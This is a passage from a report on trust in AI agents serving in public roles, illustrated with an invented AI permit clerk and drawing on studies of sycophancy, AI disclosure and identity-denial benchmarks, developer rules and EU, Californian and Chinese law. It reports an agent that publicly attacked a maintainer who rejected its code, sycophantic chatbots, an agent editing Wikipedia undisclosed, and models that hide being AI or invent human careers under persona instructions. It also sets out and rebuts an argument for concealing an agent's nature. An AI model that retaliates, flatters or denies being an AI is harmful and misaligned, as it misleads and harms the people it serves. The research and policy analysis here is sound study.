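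The answer matters less than the attention to it suggests, because in every version a person either set the agent up or posed as one. In the most likely version, that person gave a program a website, a public audience and permission to argue, then stopped monitoring it. A boss who never urged restraint on an employee of unknown temperament is usually more to blame for misconduct than one who did. The agent later argued the opposite in a comment, saying that a boss who corrects an employee only after the misconduct bears less responsibility. It also asked what an operator can do to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. An operator can switch it off, or require approval before it publishes anything about a named person.

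The episode showed other maintainers how the agent might treat them, because its instruction not to stand down applied to every refusal, not only to Shambaugh's. Anyone who closed a request from this agent or a similar one had reason to wonder what would follow. The evidence is limited, since the agent attacked one person and nobody has published how many other refusals it accepted quietly. But a volunteer could decide that reviewing such requests isn't worth the risk without knowing precisely how often an agent retaliates.

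Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and classed the attack as harm to someone who was not a user of the system. Only two of the six, matplotlib and the compiler project LLVM, had rules explicitly covering autonomous agents. The policy of SymPy, a mathematics library to which the same agent also sent code, assumed that a responsible human was behind every contribution. Someone pointed out on its mailing list that with an agent "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed an amendment, which the project closed without adopting, and the underlying issue was still open in May 2026.

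### Kind treatment and undeserved trust

Courtesy from an AI agent is a weaker reason for trust than discourtesy is for distrust, because even a badly run agent can easily be courteous. Suppose half of all AI permit clerks are well run, and that 90% of the well-run ones and 80% of the badly run ones are courteous. A resident who meets a courteous clerk should raise her estimate of the chance that it is well run from 50% to only about 53%. If the clerk is discourteous, she should lower her estimate to 33%. Now suppose that 60% of well-run clerks tell applicants about fee exemptions they haven't asked for, and only 10% of badly run ones do. A resident whose clerk does this can raise her estimate to 86%. Good treatment is much stronger evidence when a careless or self-interested operator would be unlikely to produce it.

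People seem to respond strongly to a pleasant manner, even a sycophantic one. Sycophancy is flattery or undue agreement, as in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people took advice about personal conflicts from a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more, rated it more highly and were less willing to repair the relationship with the other person than those given a neutral one. The paper also cites a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A town that asks its supplier for a friendlier AI clerk may therefore get one that is less reliable but that residents trust more.

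Ibrahim and colleagues tested one obvious remedy, warning people. They recruited 2,800 people online and analysed data from 2,610. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life over eight turns with the same version of GPT-4o, instructed to regard the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Only the banner above the conversation differed between the four groups. The first group saw no banner, the second saw a statement that the chatbot was an AI and not a human, and the third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

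The plain statement had no detectable effect on any measure. The warning about agreement lowered moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty, by 0.18 standard deviations, and trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11. The effect on moral trust is small. About 57% of people who saw no banner had more moral trust in the chatbot than the average person who saw the warning. The longer warning had about the same effect. Neither warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for.

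Neither warning clearly changed what people took away from the conversation. Participants who saw the warning about agreement were about as convinced they had been in the right (d = −0.08) and about as willing to make amends (d = +0.06) as those who saw no banner, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The study's title slightly overstates these results. Before collecting data, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The 95% confidence intervals for the two sycophancy warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right, so the results do not rule out a modest benefit. The experiment also had no group with a neutral chatbot, so the evidence that there was an influence to reduce comes from the earlier experiments. Still, the warnings offer weak protection, because people who received them felt just as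 validated and were nearly as sure of themselves.

A sycophantic permit clerk could harm neighbours through its advice as well as its approvals. Suppose a resident complains that her neighbour's objection to the porch is unreasonable. If the clerk simply agrees, she will be less inclined to talk to the neighbour, who may be right. A respectful clerk would say it understands her frustration, tell her that the neighbour is entitled to object, and explain the rule.

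Flattery differs from procedural justice, though the two can look alike in a single message, because neutrality sometimes requires an official to disappoint someone. A town can test an AI clerk for this by sending it the same application in a friendly, an angry and a tearful version. The replies may reasonably vary in tone, but they should give the same decision and the same reasons.

Courtesy still matters. The town owes residents decent treatment whether or not it is evidence of anything else, and people whom officials have treated with contempt for years may not apply without it.

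### A confidence the town would want to hear

A considerate manner also encourages people to confide in an agent. Suppose a resident, while asking the invented clerk about her porch, mentions that her brother has been living in the garden shed since he lost his flat. The shed has no residential permit, and its only heating is a gas heater. She asks the clerk to keep this to itself, but the town, which is the clerk's host, would want to know.

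The clerk cannot honestly promise the resident secrecy, because the town manager can read its logs and the software company probably can too. In Katherine Hawley's account, a trustworthy party takes care not to make commitments it cannot keep. The clerk has no authority to promise secrecy, even if doing so would comfort the resident.

The clerk can make the promises the town has authorised. The town might have decided, for example, that unless somebody's life is in serious danger, nobody will search conversations for violations and inspectors will not use what people say when they ask for advice. The clerk could then tell the resident this, ideally before she confides anything, so that she can choose what to disclose. It could give a short notice at the start and a reminder when the conversation turns to something sensitive.

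The town has to decide when the clerk should report irregularities, and both simple rules are bad. If the clerk reports every irregularity, residents will hear about it from the first person it reports and stop asking it for advice. The next family with a gas heater in a shed will get no advice about ventilation. If the clerk reports nothing, it may know that somebody has removed a wall that holds up the flat above and tell no one. The people upstairs also depend on the clerk, and they are not part of the conversation.

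Most confidences are less dramatic than the wall, and a rule that favours advice over enforcement seems right for them. The clerk can explain how to make the shed safe tonight, how to apply for permission, and where the brother could ask about housing. The heater is a harder case because carbon monoxide can kill someone in his sleep. If the town's rule requires a report, the clerk should tell the resident that it is making one, why, and what will probably happen next. A human planner should decide how to act on the report, because the agent has heard only one side and may have misunderstood it, and a wrongly reported family could lose its home.

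The clerk therefore answers to the town for how it does its job, but it does not owe the town everything it could get residents to disclose. If a manager told it to act sympathetically so that residents would admit to violations, the manager would be the one betraying them, in Baier's sense, by using their trust against them. An instruction to pass on the names of residents who criticise the mayor would be worse, because it has nothing to do with building permits. The clerk should openly decline such instructions, and the town should arrange in advance for its refusals to reach someone other than that manager, such as an auditor or the council.

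The agent should not decide on its own to write to a newspaper or publish its findings about the manager. It might be right about him, but it might also have misread a joke or been fooled by a forged message. MJ Rathbun also acted on a view of who had behaved badly. An agent that can refuse, record its reasons and refer the matter to a person with authority can protect the resident without judging the case itself.

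## What disclosure does to trust

Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI and, in fuller forms, who runs it and for whom it acts. The resident who told the permit clerk about her brother in the shed might have said less, or more, if she had known that an AI would read her message. In many experiments, disclosure has reduced trust, though one would expect openness to increase it. If the same holds for agents in public roles, someone will argue that a helpful agent should hide what it is, and that argument is better than it first sounds.

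### What an agent can disclose

A resident who learns that the invented clerk is an AI can better interpret its behavior. She knows that its patience doesn't mean anyone at the town hall has taken an interest in her porch, and that its mistakes are likely to recur in other cases. The name of the model is less useful to her unless she follows news about models. A builder who had read about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, would have had reason to doubt a clerk that ran on it. The operator's name tells the resident who can change how the clerk works, so she knows where to complain.

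She may also want to know whose interests the clerk serves. If the software company earns a fee for each approval, the neighbour who objects to the porch has a reason to check the clerk's measurements. Some evidence from human advisers suggests that such knowledge helps. In an experiment reported in *An offer you can refuse* (2016), advisers could accept or decline a third-party payment that gave them a conflict of interest. Transparency about the conflict helped people make more accurate decisions. The evidence for this benefit was clear when transparency was mandatory and much weaker when it was voluntary, and the benefit declined over time. A town would therefore do better to require the company to publish its fees than to let it choose.

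Disclosing changes matters too. If the clerk's page had given the date of the building code it was using, the woman whose lawful porch the clerk refused could have seen that the code was out of date.

Residents can learn these facts in several ways. A standing label, such as "AI permit clerk" at the top of the page, is visible to everyone who opens the page, but people stop noticing labels, and someone who receives only a forwarded letter never sees it. The clerk can also volunteer the facts when they are most useful. In a refusal, it might write that it is an AI, that no person has reviewed the case, and that a planner will do so on request. An honest answer to a direct question gives a resident exactly what she wants to know, but only if she thinks to ask.

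Many residents won't think to ask, because AI writing is hard to recognise. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found that even 69 readers with expertise in machine learning could not reliably tell which research abstracts a language model had written or edited. The readers were still confident in their guesses, and those guesses affected how they rated the abstracts. A clerk that says it is an AI only when asked would leave most residents believing whatever they had assumed.

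### When people admit to using AI

In the 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The people disclosing included professors, supervisors, subordinates, analysts and designers, and some experiments tested organisations such as investment funds. The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysing data and making art.

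*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, reports three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These appear to be changes in average ratings, so they depend on the rating scale and do not mean that a fifth of the clients left.

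Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, says the study had more than 3,000 participants, but Ober says more than 5,000, as do the researchers themselves in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (2025). The higher figure is preferable because it comes from the people who ran the experiments.

Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not the audience already knew that AI was involved. Participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

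Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Students expect a professor to grade essays herself, so when she says she used AI, they notice that she has departed from the norm. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, their 2026 follow-up, proposes that disclosure makes the conduct seem unusual, which makes the person seem less committed to the job and less sincere, and people then trust them less.

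In a test of this, 94 participants imagined working at a warehouse and saw a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Participants who learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI (d = 0.46). With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.87, so the true effect could be trivial or large. The experiment also measured the intermediate judgements without manipulating them, so it cannot establish that one leads to the next.

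A dismissal letter is probably an extreme case, because people expect a boss to put some effort into it. Other uses of AI bother fewer people. When Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about a human resources manager who said she shortlisted job applicants with ChatGPT, 54 had no concerns about whether this was appropriate. They also note that their studies covered first encounters with strangers, and that the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes routine.

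These experiments tested how disclosure affects trust when people and organisations say they use AI, not when AI agents disclose their own nature. In the invented town, they are most relevant to a human planner who admits that she drafted a refusal with AI, and perhaps to the town when it announces that an AI now does a clerk's job. The proposed mechanism fits the AI clerk poorly. Residents may feel cheated if a planner hands her work to a machine, but an AI that openly holds the clerk's post is doing its own job. In a passage from the 2025 paper quoted by Glessmer (2025), Schilke and Reimann support this distinction, arguing that people trust a human who discloses AI use even less than they trust an autonomous AI agent doing the same task.

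### A public body that discloses, and one that is found out

An experiment on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency in the United States, is closer to the town's position. For *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a paper presented in August 2025, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four health messages under the CDC's name, on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. All the messages were real CDC posts, so their quality was the same in every group.

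Some participants saw a notice that AI had generated or edited the messages. Others saw no mention of AI, or a denial that the CDC had used it. The last group read all four messages with no mention of AI, then learned that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for messages like these and had decided not to disclose it.

The early notice left the CDC's trustworthiness almost unchanged (−0.01 on a seven-point scale), and the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.17 points. Late exposure lowered trustworthiness by 0.51 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. The early notice also lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points. It made no difference whether the notice described the messages as generated or edited by AI.

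Participants who saw the early notice also learned slightly less. In Long and colleagues' regression, these participants had 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, so the drop is around three percentage points. Long and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as 17% less information.

The late group learned at the same time about the AI use and the decision to hide it, as people usually do when a secret is exposed. Early disclosure of the same AI use barely reduced trust in the CDC, so most of the damage probably came from the concealment. But the researchers measured trust in the same session, so they can't say how long the damage would last.

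Results from news organisations are less favourable to disclosure. *Feeling iffy about generative AI* found negative effects for every kind of AI disclosure it tested, though the effects varied with readers' politics, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one among 40 readers. Trust fell only after the detailed disclosure, yet about two-thirds of the readers said they preferred the detailed version. The sample is small, but a town that chose its wording by trust scores alone might tell residents less than they want to know.

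### Agents that disclose what they are

Evidence about agents themselves goes back to bots that could not hold a conversation. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had nearly 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Participants played with either a person or a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Bots that passed as human drew more cooperation than real humans did. This advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot, and they remained biased against the bot even after it had cooperated for some time.

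In the same year, Luo and colleagues published *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot, the chatbots sold as much as proficient human workers. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by almost 80%.

Newer work with language models has found broadly similar results. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment led by Fabian Dvorak of the University of Konstanz, in which more than 3,000 people played economic games for real money. Sometimes ChatGPT made the decisions for the other player. People trusted and cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was deciding, but not when they were unsure whether it was ChatGPT or a person.

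Other experiments have found little or no effect. The plain AI banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on trust. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports a study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, who showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy with different authorship labels. An AI label did not make the messages less persuasive.

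Disclosure may matter mainly when it corrects a mistaken belief, which would explain most of these results. Ibrahim's participants knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so they learned nothing new from the banner, while Luo's customers would otherwise have thought the caller was a person. The study by Gallegos and colleagues fits less well. Perhaps readers can judge a policy argument on its merits whoever wrote it, whereas a player in a game has to guess what the partner will do next.

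If this explanation is right, residents would lose little trust in an AI permit clerk whose messages repeat that it is an AI, provided it had been clearly labeled since its first day, but they could lose a great deal if they had long taken it for a person.

### The argument for concealment

The case for hiding an agent's nature runs as follows:

1. Disclosing that an agent is an AI lowers people's trust in it.
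2. When people trust a useful agent less, they cooperate with it less, and they lose by it.
3. So a beneficial agent should conceal what it is.

The bias in the 2019 game is the best evidence for this argument, because people lost the benefits of cooperating with a willing partner. A resident with the same bias might pay a consultant to check a good answer from the permit clerk.

The first premise is true in many settings, but it concerns only the amount of trust. Suppose the clerk decides 99% of simple applications correctly. Residents who take it for a person expect 97%, and residents who know it is an AI expect 90%. Concealment then moves residents' expectations closer to the truth, which is a benefit.

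But residents would owe their better estimate to a false belief, and they would draw other conclusions from that belief. A resident who thinks a person is reading her application may assume that the clerk can make an exception for her husband's wheelchair, or that the clerk in the next town would notice if this one misread the code. She may be wrong about both. When the council amends the rules, she won't think to ask whether anyone has updated the clerk's text. The town could publish an audit of the clerk's decisions next to the label, which would correct the 90% without deceiving anybody.

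Concealment would also raise trust in a bad clerk. If the clerk were right only 85% of the time, residents who took it for a person would still expect it to be right 97% of the time, and their trust would be further from its actual accuracy than if they had known it was an AI.

The second premise holds in the games, where the researchers set the payoffs so that cooperation would benefit both players. Outside the games, whether it holds depends on what people do less of after a disclosure. Some of Luo's customers may have avoided a loan they did not need. Readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* checked sources more often after a disclosure, and a resident who checks the clerk's measurement of her porch may catch an error that she would otherwise have had to pay a builder to fix. She has to file with the clerk anyway, so she is mostly at risk of becoming less candid with it and less willing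 to follow its advice, which can still be harmful.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if someone could be relied on to know which agents are beneficial. In practice the operator would decide, and an operator with a harmful agent has a strong incentive to call it beneficial. If towns accepted concealment for good agents, residents would lose one of the simplest ways to start asking whether an agent is good.

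Concealing AI use also harms people who do their own writing. Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon and found readers who suspected AI authorship in all eight categories, with about 4% of the reviews raising it prominently. Some of these readers cited strong evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow writing. An honest writer can't easily disprove such a suspicion. If towns were known to hide AI clerks, human officials who wrote a stiff letter would also struggle to show that they wrote it themselves.

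### The chance of exposure over a lasting role

A bot in an experiment has to pass as human for perhaps half an hour, while the invented clerk would have to do it for years. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone exposes the clerk, independent of earlier months. The chance of exposure within *n* months is then 1 − 0.98^*n*. Suppose also that disclosure at the start lowers trust by one unit, exposure lowers it by two, and successful concealment leaves it unchanged.

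| Length of role | Chance of exposure | Expected loss from concealment | Loss from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 22% | 0.43 | 1 |
| 36 months | 52% | 1.03 | 1 |

On these figures, concealment has a lower expected loss than disclosure for a one-year pilot and a slightly higher one for a three-year contract. The expected losses are equal at about 34 months, when the chance of exposure reaches one half.

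All the values are assumptions. Nobody has measured the monthly chance of exposure for agents in public roles, and it would depend on how often the clerk slipped and how many people at the town hall knew. Exposure could easily reduce trust more than twice as much as disclosure. In the CDC experiment, exposure lowered trust by 0.51 points, and early disclosure lowered it by at most about 0.17. If exposure did three times as much damage as disclosure, concealment would become the worse choice once the cumulative chance of exposure passed one third, which at 2% a month takes about 20 months.

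The model also favours disclosure by ignoring whatever the town gains before anyone finds out. One could instead count trust month by month, so that a disclosed clerk loses one unit every month, while a concealed clerk loses nothing until exposure and two units a month after that. Concealment then stays ahead for about six and a half years. But this version assumes that residents never get used to a disclosed AI clerk. If the penalty for disclosure disappeared after the first year, concealment would fall behind after just over two years.

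Concealment is much riskier when many places use copies of the same agent. If a hundred towns hid their use of the same AI clerk, each with an independent 2% chance of exposure per month, the chance of at least one exposure in the first month would be 87%. Residents of the other towns could then read about it and ask questions.

A town should not decide whether to disclose by this arithmetic anyway. With no chance of exposure, concealment would remain the better choice under the model indefinitely, but it would still wrong residents, because they act on what they believe about the clerk. A woman who thinks a person has already considered her case, for example, has no reason to ask for a human review.

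## Making an agent's account of its identity reliable

A town that decides to disclose that its agent is an AI still has to make sure the agent does so. A resident may reach the invented permit clerk by phone or through an unlabeled forwarded email, and then her easiest way to find out what it is would be to ask. Whether she gets a true answer depends on the model, the operator's instructions and, to a surprising degree, how she words the question.

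### Asking an agent whether it is human

Researchers at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, measured how often models say they are AIs when asked (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, *Disclosure by Design*, 2026). They put 20 versions of the question to six models under 35 sets of instructions and ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 text cases per model. They counted an answer as disclosure only if the model clearly identified itself as an AI, so evasive answers counted as failures.

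Five sets of instructions described an ordinary helpful assistant. The other thirty gave the model a human character with a name and an age. Ten of those said nothing more about identity, ten told the model never to drop the character, and ten forbade it from saying it was an AI.

As helpful assistants, all the models except EVI, from the voice AI company Hume, disclosed nearly every time. When given a human character, most disclosed in fewer than half of cases, and an order to stay in character lowered the rate further. When the instructions forbade disclosure, every model's rate fell below 1.5%. Even when the researchers preceded these instructions with a general rule to always disclose when asked, the rate stayed below 25%.

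The team also tested two of the models by voice, asking each question in six synthetic voices, for a total of 42,000 voice cases. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI did so only under some instructions. A town that runs its clerk on both a website and a phone line therefore can't assume that a test of one covers the other.

These tests were narrow. Each was a single question in English, with no earlier conversation, and the characters were private individuals, not officials. Some of the models were already old.

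*RealityTest* (2026), a later benchmark from the same institute, filled several of these gaps. It asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI, and used their answers, in five languages, to question 17 text models and 6 speech models. The models played roles such as a bank's customer service agent, an AI companion or a scammer, under instructions that did not mention disclosure. When asked directly, text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. Rates varied widely even among models from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, at 92%, while Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed 66% of the time. GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time, compared with 13% for the older GPT-4o.

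Those averages cover very different roles. Models disclosed considerably more often in customer service than in scams, so a permit clerk might disclose more often than its model's average suggests. But the wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% against 18% in text, and 37% against 10% in speech). A town manager who asks the clerk one question and gets an honest answer therefore learns little about what it will tell residents who word the question differently.

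The researchers also tested the three best models of each kind under pressure. Up to 20 earlier turns of conversation raised or lowered disclosure, depending on the model and the subject. A one-sentence order never to admit being an AI lowered it much more predictably, to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from close to 90% with no assigned role to under 5% with this order. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, three commercial models instructed to keep up a human persona did not once disclose that they were AIs in 300 attempts. Neither of the institute's tests covers models released since June 2026, which may behave differently.

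Even a model that always answered truthfully would leave many people uninformed, because they wouldn't ask directly. Only 31% of the responses the benchmark's researchers collected were direct questions about whether the other party was an AI, although participants were told to find out. In others, participants asked about the speaker's life, set it a task, or asked nothing relevant. Suppose 100 residents wonder whether the permit clerk is an AI, 31 ask outright, and it discloses this 78% of the time, the top of the range for the best models in a role. About 24 residents would get a clear answer. Some of the others might learn the truth indirectly, but the town should not rely on that.

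### Invented expertise

An agent can also mislead people about itself when nobody has asked what it is. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, how they had acquired their knowledge, then asked about their reasoning, their limits and how they could justify relying on their own judgement. Each model went through the four questions 50 times in each of six conditions, producing 19,200 responses across all models. Diep counted any acknowledgement of being an AI, including a description of the model's training or a denial of human experience.

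Models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% and 99.9% of responses in the two neutral conditions, but in 36.2% when given a professional persona. Some described attending medical school, completing a surgical residency and performing thousands of operations.

| Persona | Responses acknowledging AI identity |
|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
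| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The financial adviser and neurosurgeon personas already differed widely on the first question, at 35.4% and 3.8%. Diep tested only one wording for each persona, and the neurosurgeon's included 25 years of experience and an eminent reputation, while the adviser's was vaguer. A more detailed biography from the operator gives the model more material for a false account. That could explain much of the difference, so the result doesn't show that models are more candid about finance than about surgery.

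The average rate for individual models under these personas ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%. Larger models were not reliably more open than smaller ones, so a town can't ensure candour by paying for a larger model.

A second experiment, which used only the neurosurgeon persona, had more encouraging results. Telling the models to put honesty first raised disclosure from 22.7% to 26.2%, and telling them explicitly that they could be honest about their true nature raised it to 66.6%. Most of these models could evidently acknowledge being an AI without giving up the role. But the effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of almost 90 in another, so an operator who adds such an instruction still has to check how it affects their model.

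These figures come from models whose instructions assigned them a human past, which is a harsher test than most public agents will face. One of the 16 models tested also classified the responses, and it agreed with Diep's labels on 94.9% of a selected sample of 177. Errors at that rate could not produce the difference between 99.8% and 36.2%.

### Playing a role and claiming to be human

An agent can have a name, a manner and a job without lying. Gausen and colleagues distinguish a role, which is a function a system can perform, from identity, which is a fact about the system. An AI that tutors someone in maths can truthfully call itself their maths tutor, but it cannot truthfully say it is human. They propose that a model may stay in character until the user asks directly what it is or steps outside the fiction to check, and must then answer plainly. They wanted a rule that would protect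 people who need the truth without spoiling role-play for people who enjoy it.

Suppose the invented town calls its AI clerk "Emma Hart, Permit Officer". If a resident asks whether it is the permit officer, Emma can truthfully say yes, provided the town has given it that job, but it must say no if asked whether it is a person.

This approach works less well if a resident asks Emma, an AI agent, how long it has worked in planning. Gausen and colleagues don't require a model to disclose that it is an AI when a question merely implies that it has a human life, though it may clarify. That is reasonable in a fantasy game, where the player knows that a wizard's childhood is invented, but the resident has not agreed to a fiction. If Emma answers "twelve years, since my degree", she will give its reading of the boundary rule as much weight as a human planner's, and nothing she knows would warn her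 against doing so. An agent in a public role should therefore correct the assumption that it is human, even if nobody has mentioned AI.

An agent's name can mislead people before they ask it anything. If a letter is signed "Emma Hart, Permit Officer", most readers will assume a woman wrote it, and the town knows this. "Emma, the town's AI permit clerk" keeps the friendly name and removes the false impression. The title "chartered planner" would be false even beside a prominent AI label, because the agent does not hold that qualification.

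The wizard and the clerk differ in who set up the fiction. A person who starts a role-play with a wizard can consent to being told untrue things in it, but the operator of a permit office can't consent on behalf of the residents who deal with its clerk.

### What developers' rules require

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, lets an operator give Claude another name and personality and have it decline to reveal which model a product uses. But no operator may have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Role-play that the user has set up does not count as lying under the constitution's honesty rules. Gausen and colleagues draw a similar line, to which the constitution usefully adds the condition that the person must be sincere.

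OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, relies more on defaults. In the December 2025 edition, the assistant should not mislead users by default, but explicit instructions from a user or a developer (a company building on OpenAI's models) can override this. A developer may also assign a persona with a different name, personality and background. OpenAI's usage policies set other limits, for instance on impersonating a real person or organisation without consent. Anthropic has fixed the invented clerk's answer to one question in advance, whereas the Model Spec's honesty rule alone leaves more to the software company's instructions.

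A published rule is evidence of what a developer is trying to achieve, and it lets a town know whom to complain to if the model breaks it. But models do not follow such rules dependably. Under Anthropic's rule, an operator's order to hide being an AI should not change how a model answers a sincere question, yet Claude Opus 4.6's rate of disclosing that it was an AI fell below 5% under such an order in *RealityTest*. The benchmark counts both evasion and denial as failures to disclose, so this figure does not show how often the model claimed to be human. Evasion still leaves a resident who sincerely asks without an answer.

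The town would do best to test the clerk under the instructions it will actually use. It could collect 300 questions about the clerk's identity as residents really phrase them, in the languages they speak, and ask some of them late in long conversations. If the clerk answers every one truthfully and the cases are varied enough to count as independent, the earlier rule of thumb gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. The town would have to repeat the test after each update.

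The town can also avoid depending on the model. Gausen and colleagues suggest, among other measures, a filter that recognises questions about identity and blocks or replaces evasive answers. A fixed label on the page and a recorded sentence at the start of each call are simpler. They object that a dishonest operator can leave labels off, so they favour building disclosure into the model. That objection doesn't apply to an honest town. When an operator wants to deceive people, the model's own answer may be the only evidence a resident has, and in the tests such an operator could usually suppress it with one sentence.

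### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the broadest legal duty. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, an AI system that interacts directly with people must be designed so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty also covers systems already in use on that date.

The Act places this duty on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider is often not the party this report calls the developer. If the invented town were in the EU and bought a clerk sold under the software company's name, the company would be the provider. If the town commissioned the clerk and launched it under the town's name, the town could be the provider. The company that trained the underlying model would usually have no duty under this provision, because it applies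 to systems and not to models alone.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, explain how the Commission interprets the article. A single prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as legal assistance and complaints handling. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant" or saying that "services on this website use AI". Providers must also design the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused about it, even if it has already given the notice.

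The guidelines go further for agents, which should disclose both that they are AI and the person on whose behalf they act. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will meet people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. TomWikiAssist, which edited Wikipedia for days before describing itself as an AI, would have failed this standard. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) mentions only informing people that they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could argue in court that naming the person behind the agent is good practice and not a legal duty, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

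The article has two exceptions. First, providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission interprets this narrowly. It accepts the exception for a coding assistant that only professional programmers can use, but not for a system open to the general public, including children and people with little experience of AI. A town's AI permit clerk therefore could not rely on it. The second exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent, but not a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public.

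The duty does not apply, for example, when a human planner uses AI to draft a letter, reviews it properly and sends it herself, because she is the one dealing with the resident. The mere possibility that a human might step in does not remove the duty. Free and open-source systems are not exempt, but a supplier of a component that is not itself an AI system is. The guidelines list coding agents among the systems covered, but it is hard to say who the provider would be for a hobbyist's agent like MJ Rathbun, which was assembled from open-source software and several companies' models. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of users, so the hobbyist would be exempt if he were only a user, but might not be if putting the agent together made him its provider.

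Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), a law firm's briefing, systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Such a mark could help a newspaper or a court examine a forwarded refusal letter, but it does little to help a resident who is just reading the letter. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the "deployer", must also label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

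A company that breaches the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the supervising authority, so the resident does not have to go through the town hall.

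California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It applies only to people who use a bot with the intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. They must also intend to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. People who clearly disclose the bot are not liable, and the law puts no duty on the platforms where bots appear. An AI clerk that posed as human while refusing permission for a porch would probably be lawful under it, because the deception would not be meant to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A newer California law, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human, but it excludes bots that only provide customer service.

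China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address a different concern, emotional dependence. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. The draft probably would not have covered an AI permit clerk that answers questions about boundaries, but it might have covered one designed to console disappointed applicants.

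A resident's legal right to know that the clerk is an AI depends heavily on where she lives. Even in the EU, that right does not cover which version of the clerk refused permission for her porch.

### How outsiders can check an agent's claims

An agent can easily give a fluent answer about who runs it, whether or not the answer is true, so people who deal with it need a way to confirm what it says about itself. TomWikiAssist volunteered its operator's full name, but Wikipedia's editors had no way to check it.

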